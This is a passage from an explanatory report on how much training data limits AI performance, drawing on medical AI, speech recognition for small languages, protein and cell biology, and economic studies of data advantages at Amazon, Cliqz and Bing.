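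The two views differ less than they seem to, because DreamZero still depends on a huge collection of video and DYNA-2 needs a method that can learn from people. Dyna's results suggest that data and method work together. With the amount of labelled movement fixed at 50,000 hours, adding unlabelled video cut the error on robots by about two-thirds but didn't improve predictions for people. The extra video apparently helped the model apply what it had learned to a new body. Several of the people quoted also have a commercial interest in the question. Dexory sells data from its robots, Antioch sells simulation, and Figure has to justify a billion dollars of spending.

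### Obstacles other than data

More data can't fix a robot hand that is too weak or has no sense of touch. Even if a model can accurately predict how a person's hands move to tie a knot, a two-jaw gripper can't copy those movements. Better hands also make the data problem harder, because the model must learn to control each extra joint, and recordings from an old hand may not fit a new one.

Reliability is the other main obstacle. If failures are independent, a robot that succeeds at 99% of its steps will complete a 20-step job only 82% of the time, and one that succeeds at 90% will complete it 12% of the time. A robot's mistake can also injure someone, while a chatbot's mistake, as Jinga says, stays on the screen until somebody acts on it.

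RAND's formula applies to robots too. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails at fewer than one task in 100, a developer needs about 300 successes in a row. To show that it fails at fewer than one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000. A hundred robots that each do 100 tasks a day could complete that many in three days, but the result would apply only to the buildings they work in, because a new building has different objects and can make robots fail in different ways. Andrei Danescu, who runs Dexory, makes the same point about demonstrations, and would rather judge a robot after it has worked in a hundred places for a year or two.

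## Evidence from medicine, small languages and biology

Cars and robots differ in so many ways that it is hard to say how much of the gap between them comes from data. Medicine, speech recognition and biology allow closer comparisons, because in each field nearly the same method works on one task and fails on a related one. Too little data explains only some of these failures. In two of the best-known medical cases, the main problem was wrong labels or examples from the wrong places.

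### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye and grade it on a five-step scale. Because diabetes is common, screening programmes had already collected huge numbers of these photographs. Gulshan and others (2016), at Google, trained a network on about 128,000 of them, each graded by three to seven eye specialists. When they tried smaller training sets, accuracy stopped improving at around 60,000 photographs, about half of what they had.

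*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates Google's system after it had screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. Eye specialists regraded a random sample of 4,537 photographs. The system caught 97.0% of severe cases and correctly ruled out severe disease in 96.4% of the other patients. It graded four severe cases too low, but still high enough to send those patients to a doctor. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* describes an earlier test in Thailand that compared such a system with the people who normally grade the photographs. The system caught 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while the human graders caught 74%, but the system raised slightly more false alarms.

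The Indian figures slightly overstate how well the system performed. They leave out photographs on which the three specialists could not agree, and the system rejected 21% of photographs as unreadable, including almost a third of those from people over 60. Patients whose photographs were rejected still got a referral, but unnecessary referrals are a burden on a clinic with few doctors.

A similar product did much worse with a different camera. Zeiss sells a system that the Singapore Eye Research Institute developed on hospital photographs, which experts take with table-top cameras after widening the patient's pupils with eye drops. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a test of this system on photographs that field workers took from house to house in India, with a handheld camera and no drops. Sensitivity, the share of real cases a system detects, was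 72%, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly identifies, was 86%. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a system trained on handheld photographs of 16,247 eyes, far fewer than Google used. Its sensitivity was 94% and its specificity was 96%. The comparison favours the second system somewhat, since its test photographs came from the same survey as its training data. Even so, the first system probably did worse because of distribution shift, and training on a modest number of photographs from the right camera seems to have avoided the problem.

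The American regulator cleared the first AI eye-screening product in 2018, and Google's system got European approval a year later. Yet Brant and colleagues report only 3,440 uses of the billing code for AI eye screening from 2019 to 2023 in a database covering 107 million American patients, and more training photographs would not change that low use.

### Sepsis alerts and COVID-19 scans

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which every hour of delay matters. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records for many American hospitals, released a model that warns of sepsis. It was a form of logistic regression trained on about 405,000 patient visits, which is ample by the events-per-variable results. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Andrew Wong and others (2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with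 the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in independent tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author, lists the likely reasons, none of which is a shortage of examples. The labels did not come from a clinical definition of sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so part of its apparent skill came from doctors having already suspected an infection. And what it learned at a few hospitals didn't carry over well to others.

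The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, uses a clinical definition for its labels, replaces logistic regression with boosted decision trees, and is trained further on each hospital's own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The last two columns of the table use the alert level that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
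|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version's AUC at the same places was between 0.65 and 0.84, so the new one is clearly better. Epic changed the labels, the method and the local training together, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The alert scores are more worrying, because a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, even after local training. This means one hospital can't just copy another's settings. Even in Oregon, where the alerts were most often right, 74% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

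Models for spotting COVID-19 on chest scans failed more completely. Roberts and others (2021) began with 2,212 papers, found 62 that met basic standards of quality, and judged none of the models fit for use in a clinic. *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*, which summarises their review, gives datasets that were too small or too mixed as one reason. The mixing probably did more damage than the small size. Developers in a hurry took pictures of infected patients from one collection and pictures of healthy people from another, and *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that most of the resulting models' performance came from differences between the collections. In some cases the healthy pictures came from small children, so a network could score well by telling adults from children. Ten times as many pictures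 from the same two sources would have taught it the same shortcut. Some shortcuts also worked on pictures from other hospitals, so a model could pass an outside test by relying on them.

### Diseases with few patients

Data on rare diseases really is scarce. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* defines a rare disease as one that affects fewer than one person in 2,000. There are over 10,000 such diseases, and patients wait an average of five to eight years for the right diagnosis, according to Ho, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) in *Unifying the odyssey*. Together these diseases affect one American in ten, so the market is large, but a model needs examples of each disease separately. At 20 events per variable, a simple model with 12 variables needs 240 patients. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a developer would need every case in a population of 24 million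 to collect that many.

A screening product also needs to be more accurate when the disease is rare. Suppose a test for a disease that affects one person in 2,000 was as accurate as the Indian eye system. Among 100,000 people, it would catch about 48 of the 50 patients and flag about 3,600 people who don't have the disease, so only about one alarm in 75 would be correct. In the Indian clinics, half of the alarms for severe disease were correct, because 3.7% of the patients had it. A product for a rare disease therefore has to be far more accurate, despite having fewer examples to learn from, unless doctors use it only on patients they already suspect of having something unusual.

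Research on these products has grown quickly, but few studies test them seriously. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI*, reviewed 81 studies of AI for diagnosing rare diseases in children. They found that 94% tested the model on data from the same source as the training data, while only 26% tested it on data from elsewhere and 15% followed new patients.

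One way around the shortage is to learn from descriptions of diseases instead of patient data. Medical reference databases list the symptoms of each rare disease. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* describes a system that treats each list as one training example. It creates more examples by blending two lists, or by swapping some symptoms for vaguer or unrelated ones. DeepRare, a newer system, uses a language model to search the medical literature and gene databases and then rank the possible diseases. The survey *AI agents in clinical practice* gives its accuracy as 70.6%. DeepRare's developers first published that figure in 2025, for 109 cases with genetic data. From symptoms alone, the system ranked the right disease first about 57% of the time.

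That is impressive for diseases a specialist may see only once in a career. Much as with the ciphers, the model draws on knowledge that people have already written down, so it can't help with a disease nobody has described well. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* points out that DeepRare's results don't clinically validate it for autoimmune diseases of the brain and spinal cord. A developer still needs to test the product on real patients, who are scarce when the disease is rare.

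### Why hospitals rarely pool their records

No single hospital has many cases of a rare disease, but a thousand hospitals together might. Privacy law usually stops a hospital from sharing identifiable records without consent or a special agreement, and removing names may not make a record anonymous when the patient is the only one in the region with a certain disease. Hospitals also store the same facts under different codes and in different units. To avoid moving records, each of the four health systems in the sepsis study ran the analysis on its own patients' data and shared only the results.

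*Federated learning* applies the same idea to training. As *Artificial Intelligence in Rare Diseases* explains, the data stay inside each institution and the model learns from combined parameters. In the usual version, the process works like this:

1. A central computer sends every hospital the same model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a short time.
3. The hospital sends back the changed parameters and keeps the records.
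4. The central computer averages the copies, giving more weight to hospitals with more cases, and sends out the result for another round.

Federated learning has worked in at least two large trials. Dayan and others (2021) trained a model at 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need, and its average AUC was 16% higher than that of models trained at one site. Pati and others (2022) used scans of 6,314 patients from 71 hospitals on six continents to train a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer. The model was 33% better than one trained on public scans at outlining the part of the tumor that surgeons target. Both projects needed every site to label its cases in the same way, which is slow, and federated learning doesn't reduce that work. A model's parameters can also reveal information about the records it was trained on, so hospitals' lawyers don't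 always consider the privacy problem solved.

A company that already runs the record systems can get data more easily. Epic's customers can contribute records, with names removed, to a shared database called Cosmos. Waxler and others (2025) used it to pre-train a model on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients. On 78 tasks, such as predicting diagnoses and length of stay, the model generally matched or beat models trained for each task. The tests used past records from the same database, so a hospital can't tell from them how well the model would work on its own wards. That limit matters given how the first sepsis model performed in hospitals. A competitor without Cosmos would struggle to repeat the work, even with a better method.

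### How many hours of speech a language needs

Developers judge speech recognition by the share of words or characters a system gets wrong. The character error rate is much lower, since one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. If 8% of letters are wrong and the mistakes fall independently, about 39% of six-letter words contain at least one mistake. The acceptable error rate depends on the purpose. Munteanu and others (2006) found that transcripts of recorded lectures were useful to students if no more than about 25% of the words were wrong. Dictation needs a far lower error rate.

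The widest set of results comes from Meta, where Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (*Omnilingual ASR*, 2025) trained a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that had never had one. They grouped the languages by how many hours of transcribed speech each had.

| Speech with transcripts | Languages | Languages with under 10% of characters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 hours | 249 | 236 (95%) |
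| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 (95%) |
| Under 10 hours | 546 | 195 (36%) |

On average, the system got 3.1% of characters wrong in the first group and 18.0% in the last. Judging by the table, ten hours is enough, and that much is cheap to collect. Meta set out to collect about ten hours for each of several hundred languages by paying native speakers to answer questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances.

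The table is too optimistic for two reasons. First, a system that gets under 10% of characters wrong can still be a poor product. Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) tested 52 speech models on 39 African languages in *PazaBench*. The best, Meta's largest model, got a median of 9% of characters wrong, but it still got 34% of words wrong.

The other reason is that most of the smaller languages depend on one collection of religious readings for both training and testing. Meta's team trained a smaller model only on that collection and tested it on other people reading ordinary sentences. It got 35.7% of characters wrong, against 12.0% for a version trained on all the data, although both had trained on every language in the test. Natural speech is harder still. For 13 languages the system already covered, adding the project's new, more natural recordings to the training data cut the error on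 such speech from 39.5% to 11.5%.

Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, fine-tuned four pre-trained models on growing amounts of speech and measured a learning curve for each language. The table gives the share of words transcribed wrongly by whichever model did best.

| Language | 1 hour | 10 hours | 50 hours | 100 hours |
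|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 22% | 10% | 2% | – |
| Lingala | 33% | 23% | 20% | 19% |
| Luganda | 56% | 48% | 30% | 25% |
| Ewe | 48% | 35% | 33% | 31% |
| Bemba | 54% | 44% | 38% | 36% |

Fifty hours of speech is enough for an excellent product in Afrikaans but not for a good one in Bemba. If the trend from 10 to 100 hours continued as a power law, halving the error would take about 11 times as much speech for Luganda, close to Baidu's figure, and nearly 2,800 times as much for Bemba. These estimates are rough because each rests on only two points, but it is very unlikely that anyone will record 280,000 hours of Bemba. Error also seems to stay high for Ewe despite more data. Keli, Sanogo and colleagues (2026), in *Nufo*, gathered 174 hours of Ewe speech, the largest collection so far, and their best model got 38% of words wrong, though on a different test of their own.

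The languages themselves may explain less of this than the table suggests. The Afrikaans recordings are of people reading aloud, while the Bemba ones are conversations. Afrikaans is also close to Dutch, which has plenty of recorded speech. In many small languages, the labels are unreliable because people spell the same word in different ways, so a system can transcribe a word correctly and still be marked wrong. When Meta had speakers check samples from 206 languages, they also found recordings or texts filed under the wrong language in 20 of them.

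### Help from related languages

*How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (Muchai, Chege and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a related language helps speech recognition. One of the models in the study, MMS, has a small add-on set of parameters for each language it supports, but none for Maasai or Kalenjin. The researchers trained add-ons for both, starting either from random values or from the add-on for a closely related language, Samburu for Maasai and Sabaot for Kalenjin. Starting from the related language reduced character errors by 6–20% and word errors by 3–9%. This improvement is worth having because it requires nothing extra, but it won't make an unusable system usable. Training on all six languages in the study together was usually worse than training on each alone.

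More hours didn't make MMS accurate in the hardest languages either. Its average error fell by less than one percentage point between 150 and 450 hours, and it still got 36% of characters wrong in Maasai and in Somali. Another model, Phi-4, was still improving in five of the six languages but got worse in Swahili.

The subject of the recordings mattered much more. The team had 200 hours of general speech in Kikuyu and added 38 hours about farming. On farming speech, Phi-4's character errors fell by as much as 83%, while another 38 hours of general speech would probably have gained less than a point. MMS improved on farming speech from the same collection as the added hours, but its error on farming recordings from another source rose from 32% to 56%, apparently because it had learned features of the collection rather than the subject.

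Speech recognition can now work to some extent for a language with no training data. Keren and colleagues left 32 languages out of training, then gave the model ten transcribed recordings with each request. Character errors averaged 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for their best model without such examples. For the German phrase "was kommt als nächstes", a model without examples wrote "vas comt als nekstes", and one with examples wrote "was komt als nächstes". Half of the 32 were well-recorded languages, and results might be worse for a truly isolated one.

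Regulation matters little here, but getting permission can be an obstacle because some communities object to outside companies owning recordings of their language.

### Protein structures and fifty years of deposits

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Since 1971 biologists have put their results into a free public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It started with seven structures and held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Journals came to require researchers to deposit their structures before publication, which kept the archive complete and the format uniform. The archive's managers estimate that replacing one structure would cost about $100,000. At that price, the training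 labels DeepMind got for free would cost about $17 billion to replace.

Besides the archive, AlphaFold drew on the billions of proteins that biologists had sequenced for other purposes. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other. AlphaFold therefore compares a protein with its relatives in other species and looks for amino acids that change together, since they probably lie close together. Jumper and others (2021) report that accuracy drops considerably when a protein has fewer than about 30 relatives to compare.

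In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, about as good as a laboratory measurement, at CASP, a blind contest held every two years. It may not have needed the whole archive to do so. Ahdritz and others (2024) rebuilt the system and found that training on about 10,000 protein chains, 7.6% of the training set, gave nearly the same accuracy early in training. The assumptions built into AlphaFold, including its comparison of related proteins, evidently reduced the number of structures it needed.

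RNA, which carries copies of genes among other jobs in the cell, also folds. But Shen and others (2024) found that RNA alone made up less than 1% of the archive's 214,000 structures, or at most about 2,100. Many of those are variants of a few well-studied molecules. At CASP in 2024, according to Kretsch and others (2025), no prediction of a natural RNA with a new shape scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Good predictions mostly depended on a close relative with a known structure, and teams of human experts beat every automatic system. Programs caught up with those teams in a contest that Stanford researchers ran in 2025, but the winning program searched the archive for shapes to copy and did not use deep learning.

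Scarce data is probably the main reason RNA structures are harder to predict than protein structures, because the methods used for both are so similar. But RNA also has only four kinds of unit, compared with twenty in proteins, so comparing a molecule with its relatives gives less information. Many RNA molecules also switch between shapes, so a single structure is a poor label for them.

### Predicting how cells respond

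Biologists can switch a gene off or turn it up in living cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Drug companies would like to predict the result instead. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes about 200 million possible pairs, and nobody will test them all. Several teams have pre-trained large networks on data from tens of millions of cells, hoping to do for this problem what AlphaFold did for predicting protein structure.

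Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five such models and two other deep networks. One experiment used measurements of cells in which researchers had turned up one of 100 genes or one of 124 pairs of genes. The networks were trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then used to predict the effects of the other half. They were compared with a simple baseline that adds the two single-gene effects and uses no data from pairs. If one gene raises a third gene's activity by 2 units and another raises it by 1, the baseline predicts that turning up both will raise it by 3. Every network had a clearly larger error than this baseline.

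Adding the effects of changing two genes separately can't predict surprises, where changing both together does something that neither change does alone. A drug company would pay to find those surprises. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 of them among 124,000 measurements, and no neural network was better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change. For single genes missing from the training data, no network consistently beat the average of the training results.

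The one method that did win consistently was a simple linear model first trained on gene changes in a different type of cell. Its success is the best clue to what is missing. Pre-training on huge atlases of undisturbed cells helped only slightly, so a model can apparently train on millions of such cells and learn little about how cells respond to interference.

The number of cells in these collections is also misleading. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* used two of the main collections, each with over 170,000 cells, but they cover only 1,543 and 1,092 different gene changes, an average of more than 100 cells per change. As with the robots that practised in too few places, the extra cells make each measurement more precise but don't give the model any new changes to learn from. Labels are a lesser problem. In some experiments the gene change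 may not have worked, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did not remove those cases. All four of their datasets also came from laboratory cell lines, so they don't show how well the results would transfer to a patient's tissue. Regulation is not yet a factor because there is no product to approve.

Other groups got similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia of Pfizer found that a simple method beat the leading networks (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, 2025). *Systema* reports that plain averages did about as well as three established methods across ten datasets.

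Newer results are less one-sided but do not reverse the earlier findings. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, notes that some recent benchmarks use measures on which the large models do better, and considers the question open. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports another win for a simple method, on the related task of predicting how a new group of cells reacts to a known stimulus. The most promising results come from larger collections of cells that researchers have treated with drugs or altered genetically. Adduri and others (2025), at the Arc Institute, trained a model called State on more than 100 million such cells and reported that it beat the simple methods on the largest datasets. Most of those cells came from a single collection, which covers only 50 cancer cell lines.

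## Economic studies of what more data is worth to a company

Epic can pre-train a model on the records of 118 million patients because hospitals already run its software. Many managers and investors expect a lead like this to keep growing, because customers bring data, the data improves the product, and the better product brings more customers, until no rival can catch up. Improving a product with data from its own customers is called *data-enabled learning*. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, the economists Hagiu and Wright argue that people usually overestimate the advantage by a wide margin. Measurements from Amazon and from search engines mostly support this view, except on rare cases, where a small search engine kept improving as it used more data, up to all the data it had.

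### When a lead in data lasts

With data-enabled learning, new customers make a product more useful only if their data improves it, whereas a telephone network becomes more useful with every new customer. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, distinguishes two kinds of this learning. In *across-user learning*, data from some customers improves the product for others, as when drivers' phones reveal a traffic jam. In *within-user learning*, data from one customer improves the product for that customer, as when a music service learns a listener's taste.

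Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, model competition between firms that learn in these ways. With across-user learning, a product is worth this much to a customer:

s + f(N)

Here s is the value of the basic product without any customer data, N is the number of customers the firm has served, and f is the learning function, which rises with N and eventually levels off. Customers choose the product whose value exceeds its price by the most. A firm that is behind can therefore still win customers by charging less, and those customers' data then helps it catch up.

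An example with invented numbers shows what it can cost an entrant to catch up with an incumbent that has more data. Suppose the entrant's basic product is worth $3 a year more to each customer than the incumbent's, but the incumbent's data advantage is worth $8 a year. Both firms have the same costs, and the incumbent has cut its price to cost. The entrant must then charge $5 below cost to compete. If each year of serving customers reduces the data advantage by $2, the entrant's discount falls to $3 in the second year and $1 in the third. It can charge $1 above cost in the fourth year and $3 above cost from the fifth year on. The entrant loses $9 per customer over the first three years and recovers the money in the seventh.

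| Incumbent's lead from data | Gap closed each year | Total discounts per customer | Entrant recovers them in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $2 | $9 | Year 7 |
| $8 | $4 | $6 | Year 4 |
| $20 | $2 | $81 | Year 37 |

A lead two and a half times as large costs nine times as much to overcome, because the entrant must offer bigger discounts for more years. Few investors would wait 37 years. The second row shows that faster learning helps the entrant once the incumbent's learning function has levelled off. If the incumbent were still on the steep part of its curve, faster learning could instead extend the incumbent's lead. An entrant without a better basic product never recovers its money, because it can at most draw level with the incumbent. Entry would be even more expensive if the incumbent were also willing to lose money.

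Customers' expectations also matter when a product improves while they are using it. A customer who signs a two-year contract benefits from the data other customers provide during those two years. If everyone expects the incumbent to keep most of the market, that expectation alone makes its product more attractive.

Within-user learning protects a firm differently, by making it harder for existing users to leave. A listener who leaves a music service after five years has to train a new one from scratch. But neither service has data on a person who has never used either, so a newcomer can compete for that person on equal terms.

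### Seven tests for a company

Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, discuss seven factors that determine whether data-enabled learning gives a firm a lasting advantage. Put as questions, they are roughly these:

1. How much does customer data add to the basic product? People choose a television mainly for its picture, size and price, so better programme recommendations protect its maker very little.
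2. How soon does further data stop helping? A smart thermostat can learn a household's habits in days, and so can a rival's.
3. How quickly does the data go out of date?
4. Can rivals buy similar data or collect it themselves?
5. Can rivals copy the improvement without having the data? A button that customers' behaviour showed to be useful is visible to everybody.
6. Does one customer's data improve the product for that customer, for others, or for both?
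7. How soon can the firm turn what it learns into a better product?

A firm can fail on a single question. Protein structures remain useful for decades, which is promising on the third question, but AlphaFold was trained on structures from a free public archive, so they gave DeepMind no protection from competitors. The questions have no set thresholds, and a company that wants a number for the second has to measure its learning curve.

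### What a hundredfold lead is worth

Suppose one firm has 100 times as many training examples as its rival, and both train the same kind of model on the same kind of data. Under the power law that Hestness and colleagues found, the rival's excess error is 100^α times the first firm's, where α is the exponent of the learning curve. That is about 5 times when α is 0.35 and about 1.6 times when α is 0.1.

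Customers experience the whole error, including the part that no amount of data removes. The table puts that floor at 3%.

| Situation | Leader's error | Rival's error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.35, leader's excess error 1% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| Exponent 0.1, leader's excess error 1% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Exponent 0.35, leader's excess error 0.01% | 3.01% | 3.05% |

In the first row the rival makes twice as many mistakes as the leader, which customers would notice. In the last row it makes 4 more mistakes in every 10,000 cases, although its excess error is still five times the leader's. How soon firms get that close to the floor depends on the task. Each firm would need about 500,000 times its original data to go from the first row to the last.

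The flat curve in the second row keeps rivals from catching up with the leader quickly by collecting data, but it also makes it easier for them to compensate with a better method. At an exponent of 0.1, a method that cuts excess error by 37% makes up for having one-hundredth of the leader's data. At 0.35, the method would have to cut excess error by 80%.

### Amazon's sales forecasts

Amazon forecasts each week how much of each product it will sell, and its many products and long sales history should make it a good place to find a data advantage. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018) used the company's own records to test two ways of having more data: a longer sales history for a product, and more products in the same category.

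Theory suggests that the relative forecast error shrinks in line with 1/√N + 1/√T, where N is the number of products and T is the number of periods in the history. Going from 13 weeks of history to 52 would halve the part of the error that depends on history. Halving it again would require 208 weeks, which a company would not have until four years after the product went on sale.

Longer histories improved Amazon's forecasts, with diminishing returns. Adding more products mostly made no difference. After controlling for both kinds of data, the team also found that forecasts improved over the years, which suggests that Amazon's models got better.

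This is evidence against the idea that size alone gives a retailer an advantage. A retailer with a tenth of Amazon's range builds up each product's history just as fast as Amazon does, one week at a time. But the study didn't vary the number of customers, and a shop that sells three units of a product a week has a much noisier history than one that sells three thousand. Bajari was also Amazon's chief economist, and Amazon, which is under scrutiny from competition regulators, has reason to welcome evidence that size brings few benefits.

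### Common and rare searches

Search engines are the most-studied case of data-enabled learning, since the company learns from every click which result a user wanted. A simple comparison of common and rare queries would exaggerate the benefit of more data, because common queries are often also easy ones. Many people search for "facebook", for example, and nearly all of them want the same page.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020, Cliqz ran the same 5,000 queries through the same algorithm 12 times, using between 0.1% and 100% of its data on past clicks. Nearly 600 people then rated the results for about 500 of the queries on a seven-point scale, alongside results from Google and Bing, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

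The queries came from five groups, which Cliqz formed by ranking a week of German searches by popularity:

| Queries, from most to least common | Average searches per week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Remaining 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

For the three more common groups of queries, quality stopped improving at about 20% of Cliqz's data, and raters liked the results about as much as Google's. For the two rare groups, quality was much lower and was still improving when all the data was used. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for common ones. The two rare groups make up 74% of searches, so Cliqz was competitive on only about a quarter of searches. Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it was closing.

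The experiment is the cleanest evidence that data matters in search, because only the amount of data changed. Klein and colleagues consider their estimates cautious because they didn't retrain the algorithm on the smaller amounts of data, and retraining would probably have made its results worse. However, the curve for rare queries may look steeper near the top than it really is, because of how Cliqz reduced the data. To imitate having 90% of the data, Cliqz multiplied each count of past clicks by 0.9 and rounded down, so every link with a single click lost it. Deleting clicks at random would have kept about nine out of ten of those single clicks. The experiment also can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data, because it only took data away.

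The long tail explains why more data helps much more with rare queries than with common ones. In the earlier example of 50,000 kinds of situation, a hundredfold increase in data cut the share of new cases that were of an unseen kind from 37% to 2.4%. A firm with 100 times its rival's data therefore has most of its advantage in the rare kinds. On the most common ones, both firms have plenty of examples and are close to the floor. Whether a query is rare also depends on the size of the firm. A query that reaches Cliqz once a week would reach a search engine with 100 times the traffic about 100 times a week, enough to put it in the most common group in the table.

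This also helps explain why the results for search differ from those for Amazon's forecasts. More products gave Amazon more things to forecast but little extra information about any one of them, whereas more users give a search engine more examples of the same rare query.

### Data on the query and data on the user

The experiment at Cliqz used results that did not depend on who was searching. In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) used records from Yahoo to study what knowledge about users adds. Their data covered about 80 million searches for 67,000 different terms in the summer of 2010. They counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result, so a search failed if the user tried the top result and then came back for another.

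Yahoo's results for a search term improved as more people searched for it, and they improved faster when Yahoo had more data on those people. A click on a result for "jaguar" is more informative if Yahoo has a record that the user often reads about cars, because it can then show the same result to other car enthusiasts and a page about the animal to everyone else. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, within-user learning speeds up across-user learning. A study that measures only the number of searches per term will therefore underestimate what a large firm gains. However, the Yahoo data is observational, and terms that attract frequent users may differ in other ways.

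Smaller firms can sometimes use a larger firm's data. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, by Lei, Chen and Sen, studies a smaller search engine in China that used the market leader's autocomplete service to help produce its own search suggestions. When the smaller firm stopped using the service for a randomly chosen group of users, their clicks on the suggestions fell by 4.6%, according to Klein and colleagues. Not all of this modest loss comes from losing data, because the service supplied finished suggestions, which also depended on the leader's algorithm.

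### Deleting old searches

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied what happened when search engines, under pressure from policymakers, changed how long they stored past searches. They found little evidence that shorter storage made results less accurate, and concluded that historical data gives less of an advantage in market share than people sometimes suppose.

The finding is stronger evidence about the age of data than about its amount. Many searches concern recent events, and last week's clicks are a better guide to those than last year's. A large search engine that deletes old records still receives far more new searches every day than a small one, so the result is little evidence that a small one can compete. Schäfer and Sapi also measured quality for individual search terms, which could detect effects that a broader measure misses. Chiou and Tucker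 had no outside funding for this study, but Tucker had received money from Google for other research.

### What Google's data would do for Bing

Better results help a rival only if they bring it users. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) measured how much Bing's results improve with data, and then how much its market share would grow if its results were better.

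For the first step, they took 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing's records and followed each for a year as searches accumulated. Following the same term keeps its difficulty constant, but people's behaviour can still change. Early searchers for a news story, for example, may be keener to click than later ones. The team therefore counted only improvements that came from Bing changing its top result.

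The *click rate*, the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result, rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of past searches for a term. Each doubling raised it by about half a percentage point. The team estimates that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

A logarithmic curve has no plateau, which seems to contradict the results for common queries at Cliqz. The use of different measures may explain part of the discrepancy. Raters at Cliqz judged the first five results together, so moving the best one from third place to first might not change their rating, but it would raise the click rate. The logarithmic curve also comes only from new search terms, few of which ever become very popular.

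For the second step, the team ran an experiment with American computer users, almost all of whom used Google.

- When the team only asked Google users which search engine they wanted and helped them set it up, 1.2% chose Bing.
- When it offered them $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched. A third of those kept Bing afterwards, when they could choose freely and without pay.
- For half of the $10 group, a browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. Bing's share afterwards was 3.4 percentage points lower than in the other half, a difference small enough to be chance. The data is also consistent with a loss of up to 9 points.

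The team's model combines the two steps and predicts that giving Bing all of Google's search and click data would leave Google's share of American desktop searches unchanged at 88.9%. Each user would gain about one cent per year. Removing the other obstacles, such as inattention and people's low opinion of a search engine they have never tried, would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%.

The $10 experiment is convincing, but the data-sharing forecast is weaker, and Allcott and colleagues call it speculative. Even with the largest response to quality that fits their data, the forecast predicts only minor effects from sharing. Three of them used to work at Microsoft Research, part of the company that owns Bing, and another has consulted for Google in litigation.

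The forecast conflicts with the evidence from Cliqz less than it seems to, because Bing already had far more data than Cliqz and so had less to gain. The model also includes only Google and Bing, so it can't be used to predict whether shared data would allow a new company to enter the market, which is the case where a shortage of data stops a product from existing.

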